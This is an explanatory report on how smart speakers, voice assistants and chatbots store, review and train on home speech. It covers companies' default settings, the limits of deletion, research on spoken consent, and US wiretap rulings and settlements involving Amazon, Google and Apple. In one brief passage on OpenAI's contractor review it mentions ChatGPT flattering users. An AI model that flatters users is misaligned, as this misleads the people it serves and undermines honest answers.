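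Amazon instead let customers opt out of human review. Its earlier setting had not kept reviewers away from their recordings. But under an opt-out, review continues for everyone who never looks for the setting, while an opt-in stops it for them. Both kinds of setting leave the choice to the account holder, so a guest whose voice is recorded has no say.

Facebook said it had paused human review of audio more than a week before Bloomberg's story appeared. Microsoft at first continued the practice but disclosed it more clearly, confirming that its employees and vendors might listen to Skype and Cortana audio, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft contractors reportedly listen to Skype phone sex calls* (2019). It later moved the work to more secure sites. By January 2020 a spokesman said that the Skype grading programmes had ended, according to the Mozilla Foundation.

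These changes came after the press reports. Before then, Google, Apple and Amazon had run their programmes without asking users specifically about human listeners. Apple and Google later settled US lawsuits over accidental recordings.

### Human review in 2025 and 2026

Google and Amazon confirm on their current help pages that people still review home recordings, but those pages give only the companies' own account. The most detailed recent account from inside a review programme is about a chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT.

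*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, draws on leaked documents and real user prompts. It reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations, sometimes in full, and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. They were training it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users knew contractors were reading them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed that it also uses human review. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, it does so only for users who switch the setting on. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

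OpenAI's measures to hide users' identities have the same weakness as those of 2019. Its reviewers don't see usernames, and a filtering model removes personal information before a chat reaches them. However, OpenAI acknowledges that sensitive details can get through, and it states on its page about the filter that the model can miss uncommon identifiers. Constantin reports that reviewers may also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where in the world the person lives. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users about human readers, the company answered only after publication, by pointing to a help page.

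Later in September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegations do not concern audio from smart speakers.

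The chatbot work suggests how the review of home speech could change as voice assistants rely more on generative models. A reviewer can transcribe a request for the weather in Austin from a few seconds of sound. Amazon's reviewers now judge whether an assistant's reply was suitably personalised, which probably requires knowing more about the conversation and the household.

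## What do the companies' terms allow, and do users understand them?

Amazon, Google, Apple and Meta each publish terms on what they may keep from a voice assistant, who may listen to it and which models may train on it. All four let customers control some of this through settings, so a lot depends on the defaults. These differ between companies, and also within a company, because a recording and its transcript often come under separate rules.

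### The terms in late 2026

Amazon publishes one set of privacy answers for both Alexa and Alexa+. Google has two assistants in people's homes because it is gradually moving its speakers from Google Assistant to Gemini for Home, which uses generative models. Apple publishes one document for all Siri users and another for those who opt in to sharing more. Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) covers the company's Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses, which have a camera, microphones and an assistant that responds to "Hey Meta". The same rules apply when the glasses are worn at home.

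| Assistant | Saves audio by default | Saves transcripts by default | Trains generative models on them | Human review | Retention | What deletion reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa and Alexa+ | Yes | Yes | Trains "machine learning models", type not given | An "extremely small sample" | Until the user deletes them, or 3 or 18 months if the user picks that | Recordings and transcripts, but not trained systems or de-identified copies |
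| Google Assistant | No | Depends on the Web & App Activity setting | Not stated | Samples of saved audio | A period the user picks, sometimes less | Saved recordings |
| Gemini for Home | No | Yes, for adults whose voices it recognises | Yes, on transcripts, while Home History is on | Yes, but of audio only with separate consent | 18 months by default; 24 hours with Home History off | Activity in the user's account and in Google's storage |
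| Siri | No | Yes in the February 2026 terms (see below) | Fine-tunes Siri and speech recognition models, but not Apple's foundation models | A subset; only Apple employees hear audio | Up to two years, longer for reviewed items | Transcripts stored on the device |
| Meta glasses (US) | Yes | Yes | Probably; the data improves Meta AI | Yes, with the pitch of the voice changed | Up to one year | The recording, its transcript and related data |

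The entry for Siri transcripts is based on the February 11, 2026 version of Apple's document for all users. Under those terms, Apple stored transcripts of everyone's Siri requests for up to two years, could review a subset of them, and could use them to fine-tune Siri and its speech recognition models. Under the opt-in terms of October 26, Apple may store both audio and transcripts from people who agree, but it is unclear from those terms whether Apple still keeps everyone else's transcripts.

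Between those two dates, Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that runs partly on the device and partly on servers called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says it neither stores nor can see the personal data these servers handle, and that outside experts can check this. Conversation history syncs between a user's devices through iCloud. The June announcement did not list the HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, among the supported devices, so requests spoken to it may well still go through the older system.

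Meta's entry on training is also less certain than the others. The notice says Meta uses recordings and transcripts to improve Meta AI, its generative assistant, but uses the word "training" only for speech technologies, such as models that turn audio into text. The Decoder's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses now record your voice by default* interprets the policy as allowing Meta to train its AI models in general on the recordings.

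None of these products listens continuously unless someone asks it to. The closest is Live AI on Meta's glasses, an extended session in which the wearer can keep talking to the assistant. According to Sunglass Hut, which sells the glasses, the wearer has to start the session, a light stays on until the session pauses or ends, and the wearer can delete the session history afterwards. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* adds that Meta stores the images the assistant analyses in these sessions and that contractors label some of them to train its models.

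Gemini for Home has a feature similar to Alexa's Follow Up Mode. During a Gemini Live conversation, the smart speaker's microphone stays on so that anyone in the room can ask a follow-up question, and it turns off after a short silence. Google asks users to make sure that others at home know about this. Both features make it hard to separate requests from ambient speech.

### The words and the sound

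When an adult who has set up Voice Match, Google's speaker recognition, asks a speaker running Gemini for Home a question, the audio goes to Google, which transcribes it. Google keeps the audio only if the user has turned on a setting called "Improve Google services with voice, audio and Gemini Live recordings". It saves the transcript in Home History for 18 months unless the user changes the period. While Home History is on, Google uses this activity to improve its services, including by training generative models, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. By default, Google may therefore train on the transcript without keeping the audio.

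Google is not quite consistent about whether Home History is on by default. One passage of its privacy page begins "When you turn on Home History", as if the user had to act. But the disclosure that users acknowledge says that Google will save activity for 18 months by default and that they can turn this off. The page also says that Home History is off by default for older teenagers and locked off for younger children and for guests. Google would not need to make an exception for older teenagers if the setting were off by default for everybody, so it is almost certainly on by default for adults.

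Google has partly answered whether speech recorded at home trains Gemini. On a help page for its Google Home app, the company says it doesn't use personal data to train any generative models outside Google Home. Transcripts therefore train the models behind the home assistant. Google's promise is weaker because it doesn't say whether a transcript still counts as personal data after the company removes the user's identity from it.

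Amazon makes a similar distinction for customers who choose not to save recordings. It deletes the audio after processing the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in that chat, and uses it partly to improve its services. For these customers, Amazon also deletes the household's voiceprints, so Alexa can no longer tell people apart. Amazon handles speech differently on the Alexa website, where it transcribes what someone says into the microphone, deletes the audio automatically and treats the text as if the person had typed it.

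Google promises not to use audio recordings from its home devices to personalise ads, but it may use the text of requests to Google Assistant. It doesn't show ads based on conversations with Gemini for Home.

Audio can reasonably be treated as more sensitive than a transcript because it captures the speaker's voice, which relatives can recognise, and whatever else was going on in the room. But a transcript of a request for a reminder about a chemotherapy appointment reveals the diagnosis just as clearly as the recording does. A text-based generative model can use the transcript but not the audio, so a company training one loses very little by leaving audio storage off, whereas a company training a speech recognition model needs the recordings.

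### How Google tells a guest from a resident

Google says it does not train its models on recordings or transcripts of guests whom Gemini for Home cannot identify. It stores the transcripts temporarily to fix technical problems. This is the most generous rule for visitors in the five sets of terms, and it avoids an objection to most settings, that the account holder chooses for everyone.

The rule works only as well as the speaker recognition. If the system mistakes a visiting sister for the account holder, her request goes into the account holder's history, and from there into training. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) mentions earlier research that found high error rates in assistants' voice profiles, though Google may have improved its own since. The rule covers guests' interactions with the assistant, but Google doesn't explain what happens to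 a guest's voice in the background of somebody else's request. The Samsung test data suggest that such background speech is much more common than false wakes.

Google's promise about guests would seem to also cover residents who never set up Voice Match, since they stay unidentified. But residents who want a personalized assistant have to give Google a voiceprint. Google can then link their requests to an account and, if Home History is on, train on those requests.

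### What deletion reaches

Amazon is unusually frank about the limits of deletion. It says that if it has used a customer's data to improve its services, it may "continue to retain and use the systems trained on your data" after deleting the data.

Every recording used in training adjusts the same weights, so the finished model has no separate entry for one household to erase. To remove that household's influence exactly, Amazon would have to retrain the model without its recordings, which would be very expensive to do for every deletion request. US regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models trained on unlawfully kept data, but an ordinary deletion request does not have that effect under Amazon's terms.

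The other companies' models work in the same way, whether or not their terms mention it. Meta tells users that after deletion it will no longer use a recording to improve its products. This promise covers future training, but the notice doesn't specify what happens to a model that Meta has already trained on the recording.

Amazon may also keep copies of deleted data that no longer point to the customer's account. If a customer has complained about a response, for example by saying "Alexa, I have feedback", Amazon keeps a copy of the transcript. Anyone who has moved their account between Amazon's national marketplaces has to delete the history for each one separately. While a deletion is under way, Alexa may still use the data to personalise its answers.

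According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers read some chats with Gemini, Google's assistant for phones and computers. Google keeps those chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. By then it has disconnected them from the user's account, so the user can no longer delete them.

Apple (2025) says it processes Siri requests under a random identifier instead of the user's account. Apple now says this identifier changes several times an hour. A thief or a curious employee would therefore have trouble piecing together one person's requests. But the same design makes it harder for Apple to find and delete that person's requests when asked, and the deletion controls in its terms cover the transcripts on the user's own device. Amazon instead ties recordings to an account, which lets customers hear and delete each one but also lets Amazon know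 whose they are.

When a user turns off saved audio for Google Assistant, Google stops adding to the saved recordings but doesn't delete the existing ones. It stops using those for technologies such as Voice Match, but may continue using them for other audio technologies until the user deletes them.

If Meta's systems detect a false wake, meaning that the wearer did not intend to activate the assistant, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days of detection instead of keeping it for up to a year. If the system misses a false wake, as Samsung's model often did, Meta treats the recording as a normal request and can keep it for up to a year. Meta doesn't publish its detection rate, so the public can't know how many recordings fall under the 90-day limit.

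Choosing not to save audio doesn't necessarily stop a company from training on it. Google states that its saved-audio setting doesn't control federated or ephemeral learning, neither of which needs recordings saved to the user's account. Some training methods, such as ILASR, delete each recording soon after training on it. Amazon doesn't specify in its terms whether it uses such a method on requests from customers who chose not to save recordings.

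### The end of local processing on the Echo

Until March 28, 2025, some Echo owners could keep their recordings from reaching Amazon by choosing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device process the audio itself. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that Amazon then withdrew the option and moved the people using it to "Don't save recordings".

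The two options offer different protection, though they sound alike. Audio that never leaves the house can't leak from a server, and no contractor can hear it. Under the replacement, the audio goes to Amazon, and the customer relies on Amazon to delete it.

Amazon explained in an email to affected customers that it was expanding Alexa with generative features that need the processing power of its cloud. That explanation is plausible for long conversations. Apple runs generative models on its devices, but the most capable one requires recent and fairly expensive hardware, such as an iPhone 17 Pro or a tablet with 12 gigabytes of memory, and an Echo Dot is far cheaper. The explanation is less convincing for timers and light switches, which the affected devices had been handling locally. Amazon could presumably have kept local processing for simple requests and told customers that the generative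 features wouldn't work with it. Supporting two systems would have cost money, and that may be the real reason, but Amazon did not say so.

Amazon also said that less than 0.03% of customers used the option. But it worked on only three models, the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only in the United States with the device set to English. Amazon has not published the number of eligible customers. If 1% of all customers were eligible, up to 3% of those eligible used the option. Eligible customers also had to know that the option existed and look for it, so the low figure doesn't show that few customers care where their recordings go.

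### What Google changed in 2026

In late May 2026, Android Authority (2026) reported that Google was adding new history settings, including one called "Save Media" that covers audio. Tom's Guide's *Google wants to train its AI on your search history* later explained how to opt out and advised readers to uncheck the Save Media box immediately. A smart speaker owner might reasonably conclude that Google had started training AI on recordings made at home.

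Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* describes a narrower scope for the new settings, which apply to Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. The page explicitly excludes Google Assistant and Gemini Apps, which keep their history under other settings. Gemini for Home also has its own setting.

The change does affect people who speak their searches into a phone. An earlier version of Google's help page on saved audio covered recordings from Search, Assistant and Maps, and users had to turn saving on. The current version mentions only Assistant. Recordings of voice searches have moved to Search Services History, where Google saves them if the history setting is on and the Save Media box is checked. The history setting initially matches the user's previous choice for Web & App Activity, an older and broader setting, so people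 who had left that on will find the new one on too.

Google doesn't state on its pages whether the Save Media box, the most important setting here, is checked by default. If it is, Google has turned an opt-in for voice-search recordings into an opt-out. Tom's Guide advises users to uncheck the box, which suggests that at least some users find it checked but doesn't prove that it starts that way.

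While Search Services History is on, Google may use it to train generative models. Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* says the company first disconnects training data from the user's account and keeps it for up to four years. Google also says it will ask permission before sending media, including recordings, to outside reviewers. After a user deletes their history, a disconnected copy can therefore remain in the training data for years.

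By now, a person who talks to a Google speaker, uses Gemini on a phone and sometimes searches by voice has at least seven settings to check:

- the voice and audio box in Web & App Activity, for Google Assistant
- Home History, for transcripts from Gemini for Home
- the recordings setting for Gemini for Home
- Keep Activity, for chats and transcripts in Gemini Apps
- the audio and Gemini Live setting in Gemini Apps
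- Search Services History
- Save Media

Turning off one audio setting does not turn off a related one. Google warns, for instance, that turning off the audio setting in Gemini Apps does not change the one for Gemini for Home, although both concern recordings of the same person talking to a model called Gemini.

### Four ways to obtain consent

When terms are accepted at registration, the account holder agrees once, during setup, and the terms cover all later use. For Gemini for Home, one person's acknowledgment applies to all current and future devices and users in the home, and Google leaves it to that person to discuss the terms with children and guests. US courts have had to consider whether such an acceptance legally binds the rest of the household.

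Home History appears to be opt-out for adults, meaning that it is on unless the user turns it off. Amazon's storage of recordings is also opt-out. Meta used to let US owners of its glasses opt out of voice storage but withdrew that option in April 2025. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) quotes the email that told customers. Since then, owners have been able to delete recordings one at a time or all together, but they can prevent storage only by not using the voice assistant.

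Meta has no technical need for that arrangement, because it gives owners more choice elsewhere. In the European Union, owners can still opt out, as Engadget reports. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) for India, which took effect on the same day as the American one, the company stores transcripts by default but lets users turn this off. It stores Indian users' audio only if they choose it, whereas it keeps American users' recordings for up to a year. Indian owners may also let other people use the voice controls through their account only if those people have enabled the feature through their own accounts, or if the owner is their legal representative.

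An opt-in setting is off by default. Apple uses one for Siri audio, and Google uses one for saved audio on both of its home assistants. An opt-in can still cover people who never made the choice. Apple asks about improving Siri during setup of an iPhone or iPad, and the answer carries over to any new Apple device the owner later sets up with that phone, if Siri is turned on. Someone who said yes on a private phone two years ago may then put a HomePod in a shared kitchen with audio sharing already on. They can change the setting, but it is several menus deep in the Home app, according to Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*.

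The fourth way is to ask aloud. Alexa does this for skills, the apps that other companies make for it, through a feature called Voice-Forward Consent. Amazon does not use the feature to ask about training, but it is the most developed example of an assistant asking for permission in conversation. Asking aloud is also the only method that could reach a person who has never opened the assistant's app.

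Seymour and colleagues describe how it works with a ride-hailing skill. The user asks for a taxi, and the skill explains why it needs a name, a location and a phone number. Alexa then asks whether to share these and tells the user to say "I approve" or "no". Earlier research had found four problems:

1. The user has about eight seconds to answer.
2. Speech can convey only a little information before it becomes tedious.
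3. Withdrawing permission takes a different route from giving it.
4. The user can't hear whether a request comes from Amazon or from the skill.

There is also the question of who said "I approve". It might have been a ten-year-old who wanted the app to work.

Seymour and colleagues ran a Delphi study to find out what spoken consent should include. In a Delphi study, experts rate proposals anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The researchers recruited eight experts from universities, industry and public policy, and drew up 41 possible requirements from European data protection law, published research and research ethics guidelines. The experts rated each requirement from 1 to 5 on whether it was relevant, whether a company could act on it and whether people could use it.

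Seven requirements scored very highly on all three counts in the first round. Consent should require a clear affirmative statement, and users should be told how to withdraw it and be able to do so with a voice command. Consent requests should use a voice that listeners can tell apart from the skill's, and Alexa should announce whether the data will be used to track the person. Each skill should publish a written privacy policy, and the platform should check these policies regularly.

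The list is useful, but it comes from eight experts, none of them a practising lawyer. The study doesn't show that ordinary users would understand a request that met all seven requirements. The experts also disagreed about whether spoken consent can work at all. European law sets such strict conditions for valid consent that reading everything out would make the assistant unusable, so several experts expected a written policy to supplement the spoken question. One thought it misleading to ask for consent if the company has another legal ground and would process the data anyway. Another warned of a repeat of cookie banners, where companies used long lists of choices to discourage people from opting out.

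Most of the training defaults would fail one of the seven requirements, the clear affirmative statement. Apple's and Google's opt-ins for audio meet it, at least for the account holder. Home History and Amazon's default storage do not, because they apply without any action by the user.

### What users know

Amazon and Google now tell users that people may listen to recordings, which the companies did not make clear before the 2019 leaks. This leaves users to read the terms themselves, but the research that Seymour and colleagues review suggests that many have only a vague or mistaken idea of how assistants work.

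Users often believe, mistakenly, that the device actively listens all the time. Outside tests don't support this belief, but false wakes reinforce it. People who find a recording of an ordinary conversation in their history tend to doubt the company's good faith. Users are also unsure which privacy controls exist, and many assume that Amazon makes all of Alexa's skills. Those who assume this can't give informed consent to share data with another company, because they don't know that one is involved.

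Some people who have concerns still use assistants because they trust outside protections, particularly privacy law. Skipping the terms may be a sensible way for them to save time, if the law protects them as they assume. For voice storage by Meta's glasses, that assumption is wrong for American owners and closer to correct for European ones.

Better wording would solve only part of the problem. The same review cites studies showing that almost all the written material people get when making consent decisions is too complex to understand easily, and that screen design significantly changes how many people accept. This effect of design makes a high acceptance rate poor evidence that people agree with the terms. One proposed remedy is to delegate the choice to someone more expert, but in one study about half of users still wanted to decide for themselves.

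Most of this research predates the arrangements in the table. It deals with whether people know that a device records and that they can delete the recordings. With Gemini for Home, users also have to understand something harder, that a company can discard the audio of a request and still train a generative model on its words. Someone who has checked that audio saving is off could easily believe that their requests won't be used for training.

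### The case for collecting by default

The companies' best argument for collecting recordings by default is that people who volunteer them are not typical users. This builds on Amazon's reason for training on real interactions, which is that its customers' speech varies. Meta says its products will recognize a regional dialect better if people who speak it store their recordings. If they don't, the assistant will keep working best for people whose speech it already recognizes. People whose speech it keeps getting wrong have less reason to use it, let alone volunteer recordings.

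A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 2% of an assistant's customers speak a certain dialect. If the company collects recordings from everyone, the dialect speakers provide about 2% of them. If it instead asks for volunteers, and 10% of the other customers agree but only 5% of the dialect speakers do, the dialect speakers' share falls to about 1%.

A very large company could correct the share more easily than it seems, though. With 100 million customers, it would still have 100,000 volunteers who speak the dialect. If each made 100 five-second recordings a month, they would produce nearly 14,000 hours of audio a month, about twice the labelled set that Amazon's researchers used in 2019. Engineers could draw more heavily on those recordings in training. At the same rate of volunteering, a language with 20,000 customers would yield only about 140 hours a month, so the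 default would make a real difference there.

Drawing more heavily on volunteers does not fix every bias, because volunteers may differ from their neighbours in ways the company can't measure. Perhaps they live in quieter homes or have fewer children. The companies have not published a comparison of models trained on volunteers' speech with models trained on everyone's, which would be needed to settle the point.

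Apple and Google show that a company can run a major assistant while storing audio only from people who opt in. If too few volunteers speak a particular dialect, the company can also pay people who do to record speech. This costs more per hour than collecting audio from customers, and read or staged speech is less like a hurried request across a noisy room, but the speakers know what they are agreeing to. If a company stores customers' audio by default, it saves the cost of recruiting, but customers lose privacy, as do guests and children who had no say.

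The argument from accents also applies much more to audio than to text. A transcript doesn't preserve a speaker's accent or the acoustics of the room. If the speech recognition model mistranscribes a dialect speaker, the transcript contains the mistake, and no reviewer can correct it by listening once the company has deleted the audio. Yet Google collects transcripts by default and audio only if users opt in. To justify that default by the need for representative data, Google would have to point to what transcripts do preserve, which is people's vocabulary and the things they ask about. These help a generative model answer a wider range of people well, but they also contain most of the private information.

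## When is recording people at home illegal in the United States?

American wiretap laws prohibit recording conversations without consent, so the legality of a recording made at home can depend on whether a partner, child or guest agreed to it. Accepting a company's terms shows, at most, that the account holder consented. Legislatures wrote these laws with telephones and hidden microphones in mind, and since 2019 courts have been working out how to apply them to a speaker that someone in the household chose to buy.

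### One-party and all-party consent

The federal wiretap act makes it illegal to intentionally intercept a spoken conversation, or to use or disclose one knowing that it was intercepted illegally. But people may record conversations they take part in, and an outsider may record with the prior consent of one participant. This one-party rule does not protect anyone who records in order to commit a crime or a tort, which is a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy.

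Some states are stricter than the federal government. In California, Section 632 of the penal code requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. Suppose a smart speaker in the kitchen records Ana telling her husband Ben about a medical appointment, and only Ben has agreed to be recorded. His consent would satisfy the federal rule but not California's. State law applies alongside federal law, so a company can comply with federal law and still break state law.

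The plaintiffs in *Garner v. Amazon*, the case that produced the court figures on false wakes, came from Washington, California, Pennsylvania, Florida, New Hampshire and Maryland. All six states have some form of all-party consent rule, which is presumably why the lawyers chose plaintiffs from those states.

### How the Alexa case narrowed

Kaeli Garner sued Amazon over Alexa recordings in June 2021. Within a year, Judge Lasnik dismissed the account holders' wiretap claims because they had consented to the recording (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed*, 2022). Other household members kept their wiretap claims, and account holders could still argue that Amazon had deceived them in breach of Washington's Consumer Protection Act.

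In July 2025 Lasnik let the account holders sue as a class but refused to let the other household members do so. According to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025), the other household members had no method to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person. Amazon files recordings by account, and these people were recorded under someone else's account. To pick out one person's voice, someone would have to listen to the recordings or match them against a voiceprint, and either would intrude on the household again.

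When Lasnik ruled on March 31, 2026, he had before him a deception claim on behalf of a very large class and wiretap claims by a few individuals.

### Why the deception claim failed

To win under the Washington act, plaintiffs need an unfair or deceptive practice in trade or commerce that affects the public interest. It must also have caused an injury to their business or property. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The account holders accused Amazon of failing to disclose four things:

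- Alexa has false wakes, and its recordings start slightly before the wake word.
- Amazon kept and used false wakes even after confirming that nobody had been talking to Alexa.
- Amazon did not always carry out requests to delete recordings, and it kept the transcripts anyway.
- Amazon's security measures covered only a small percentage of the staff and contractors who had access.

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected the first accusation because Amazon had disclosed both facts. Its FAQs had mentioned the audio from before the wake word since 2014. Customers never had to accept the FAQs, but Judge Lasnik counted them because the test is the overall impression that a company's accessible disclosures give a reasonable consumer. The fourth accusation failed because the plaintiffs did not identify any misleading statement about security.

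For the other two, Lasnik assumed that Amazon had misled people for at least part of the period, but the plaintiffs still lost. Amazon had undisputed evidence that no human had reviewed their false wakes, and none of them claimed to have tried to delete a recording. Their remaining argument, the one most relevant to training, was that Amazon had taken valuable voice data and used it without paying them. Lasnik was willing to assume that this was an injury to property. But the plaintiffs offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading, so they couldn't show that those disclosures had caused the loss.

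Account holders lost their wiretap claims because they had accepted Amazon's terms, and they lost the deception claim because they had not read its disclosures. These results are legally consistent because a contract can bind customers who never read it, but customers must have seen a statement to be misled by it. A customer who had read the FAQs before 2019 and bought an Echo because of them might have had a stronger deception claim.

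The plaintiffs also objected that Amazon used Alexa data to improve or develop other products. Lasnik saw no deception in that either, because Amazon had told customers it would use the data to improve its services and had never limited "services" to Alexa. By that reasoning, Amazon could use home recordings to train a model for a very different product of its own without deceiving anyone under Washington law. Whether it had recorded the speech legally is a separate question.

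### Requests and false wakes

When someone asks Alexa for the weather, Amazon is the other party to the communication. The federal act lets a party record, so it does not prohibit Amazon from recording the request. Lasnik reached the same result under Washington law on the basis of consent. He reasoned that the device can work only by recording the request, so a person who deliberately uses it agrees to the recording.

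The plaintiffs argued that recording a request on the device for local processing differed from streaming it to Amazon's servers. Lasnik replied that the issue was consent to the recording itself, wherever the processing took place. Under his reading of Washington law, the local processing that Amazon used to offer on some Echo models would not affect a wiretap claim about a request.

In a false wake, by contrast, two people are talking to each other and Amazon is not part of the conversation. Amazon relied on *State v. Townsend*, a 2002 case in which Washington's supreme court held that a man who communicated by email and a chat program had consented to having his messages recorded. Email works only if a computer keeps the message, and the chat program had warned him that the other person might save a copy. Lasnik found that false wakes were not comparable, because people talking in their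 own home are not using any technology to communicate.

The state's statute requires that a device be "designed to record" conversations, and Amazon then argued that Alexa isn't designed to record those not meant for it. Lasnik answered that Alexa is designed to record speech, and that an accidental recording still falls under the statute. He saw some merit in another argument, that false wakes are too short or garbled to count as conversations, because Washington courts exclude unintelligible sounds. But not every false wake is that short or garbled, so someone would have to review the recordings one by one.

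Federal law also requires the interception to be intentional, and Amazon said its false wakes were not. Lasnik observed that Amazon had sold the devices knowing that about 1 recording in 100 would be a false wake, and he left the question for trial. Both positions have some merit. Nobody at Amazon decides to record a particular family argument, and its engineers try to reduce these errors. Yet a company that sells millions of devices with a known error rate can be certain that some of them will record private conversations, even if it can't predict which ones.

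The order leaves at least two questions open. One is whether the federal one-party rule makes a false wake legal whenever the account holder is part of the conversation. It might, if account holders have agreed to Amazon's recording in general. Amazon could then legally record a wife's conversation with the husband who registered the speaker, but not her conversation with a visiting friend. All-party states would reject that argument in both cases.

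The second question concerns a genuine request recorded with somebody else's voice in the background. Amazon is a party to the request, but not to a partner's phone call across the room. Lasnik's order deals only with requests and false wakes, so it leaves this question unanswered. Background voices probably add more ambient speech than false wakes do, so the question may matter more than the one he is sending to trial.

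### Two spouses, two results

Amazon also argued that some people who had never registered a device were bound by its terms because their spouses had acted as their agents. An agent can commit another person to a contract if that person's words or conduct give the agent good reason to think the person has authorized it.

Michael McNealy, from New Hampshire, and his wife had bought their first Alexa device together, and she registered it. He had let her use his name and do whatever she wanted on his behalf with electronic equipment, and she programmed functions he had asked for. Lasnik held that she had acted for both of them and dismissed McNealy's claims.

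Lorlie Tesoriero, from Washington, lived with a device that her husband seemed to have bought and set up without involving her. Amazon's only evidence that he had acted as her agent was her answer when asked who opened the box and put the device together. She said that she wasn't technically minded and left such things to him. Lasnik thought that a person could reasonably read this as permission for her husband to handle any technical task, but that other readings were also reasonable. Amazon had therefore failed to prove agency at this stage, though it could still persuade a jury.

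The two households' outcomes differed because of a joint purchase and a broad permission, and many couples would struggle to say which household theirs resembles. The result also favours the partner who took less interest in the device. It could have been different in California, where a federal court in *Tice v. Amazon* read state law as treating marriage alone as enough to create agency, and enforced an arbitration agreement against a spouse who had not signed it. Lasnik found no sign of such a presumption in Washington.

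Amazon also argued more broadly that its terms bound other users, because the account holder accepts them for "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". Lasnik accepted that people who knowingly take the benefits of a contract must also accept its burdens. But Tesoriero and the others were relying on wiretap statutes, not on any promise in Amazon's contract, and using an appliance that someone else bought doesn't show awareness of the terms behind it. Nobody has to sign in to talk to an Echo. Lasnik contrasted a New York case in which a husband had used his wife's Amazon account to make a purchase, implicitly presenting himself as the account holder.

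That reasoning is a problem for any company that relies on one person to accept terms for a whole home, as Google does with Gemini for Home. But a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one concerned Amazon's contract.

### When staying in the room counts as consent

If Tesoriero had not agreed through her husband or the terms, she might still have agreed by her behaviour. She knew that Alexa responded to its wake word, had created a voice profile to help it understand her accent, and had set how it should address her. Lasnik decided that none of this proved she knew, before the lawsuit, that Alexa might record conversations around it.

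After she sued in 2021, she did know. She kept living with the device and using it, so under *Townsend* she had impliedly consented to being recorded in any later false wakes. Her state claim now covers only false wakes from before the lawsuit.

The same logic could apply to anyone in Washington who reads about false wakes and keeps using the speaker. Each news story about them would then make future claims a little harder to win, without reducing the number of recordings. This is also a strange kind of consent for someone who didn't choose the device, because they would have to persuade the rest of the household to unplug it, or move out, to withhold that consent. Lasnik did not have to consider a person who knew about false wakes but never used Alexa, such as a babysitter or an elderly parent.

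The ruling left the six plaintiffs' wiretap claims as follows:

| Plaintiff | State | Who registered the device | Wiretap claims after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garner | California | Garner | Dismissed |
| Johnson | Pennsylvania | Johnson | Dismissed |
| McNealy | New Hampshire | His wife, as his agent | Dismissed |
| Tesoriero | Washington | Her husband | State claim for false wakes before the lawsuit; federal claim for false wakes |
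| Babani | Florida | Someone else | State claim; federal claim for false wakes |
| Watkins | Maryland | Someone else | State claim; federal claim for false wakes |

The court let the Florida and Maryland claims proceed because Amazon had not analysed those states' laws separately, so the ruling is weak evidence that the claims would succeed at trial.

In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lasnik to restore the class deception claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence about what Amazon disclosed. Amazon opposed the request on May 15, according to the case history in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. No later ruling appears to have been reported. Unless the request succeeds, only three people's claims remain, and other households with an Echo would receive no money if those three won.

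### The Google and Apple settlements

Google and Apple both settled before trial, and neither settlement is a finding that the company broke the law. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026), Google denies all wrongdoing and agrees to pay $68 million.

The Google suit began in July 2019, the month VRT NWS published its report on the Dutch-language reviewers. The plaintiffs alleged that devices with Google Assistant recorded people who had neither said the wake word nor pressed a button, and that Google passed recordings to outside contractors without consent. They also alleged that the devices could start recording to collect data for improving speech recognition, or in response to sounds like breaking glass. Their claims included breaches of the federal wiretap act, California's Section 632 and Google's contract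 with its users.

As in *Garner*, buyers could sue as a group more easily than people whom a device had overheard could. In December 2022 the court certified a class of purchasers for claims of breach of contract and unfair competition. It refused to certify two other classes, one of users recorded in false wakes and one of users whose recordings had gone to a human reviewer.

The settlement nevertheless pays both kinds of people. It covers anyone who bought a Google-made device between May 18, 2016 and March 19, 2026, and anyone whose communications were obtained by Google Assistant through a false wake or sent to an outside review company in that period, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*.

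Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave the settlement final approval on October 13, 2026. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people had filed claims. Purchasers can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people in the privacy group about $2 to $10. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million in fees and $1 million for costs. This leaves about $44 million, or an average of about $30 per claimant, before the expense of notifying people and processing claims. Payments could not begin until the court entered a final judgment.

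The person who bought the speaker therefore gets several times as much as a person who was only recorded by it. The difference probably reflects how the claims had fared in court rather than the privacy harm, which was if anything greater for people who had never chosen the device.

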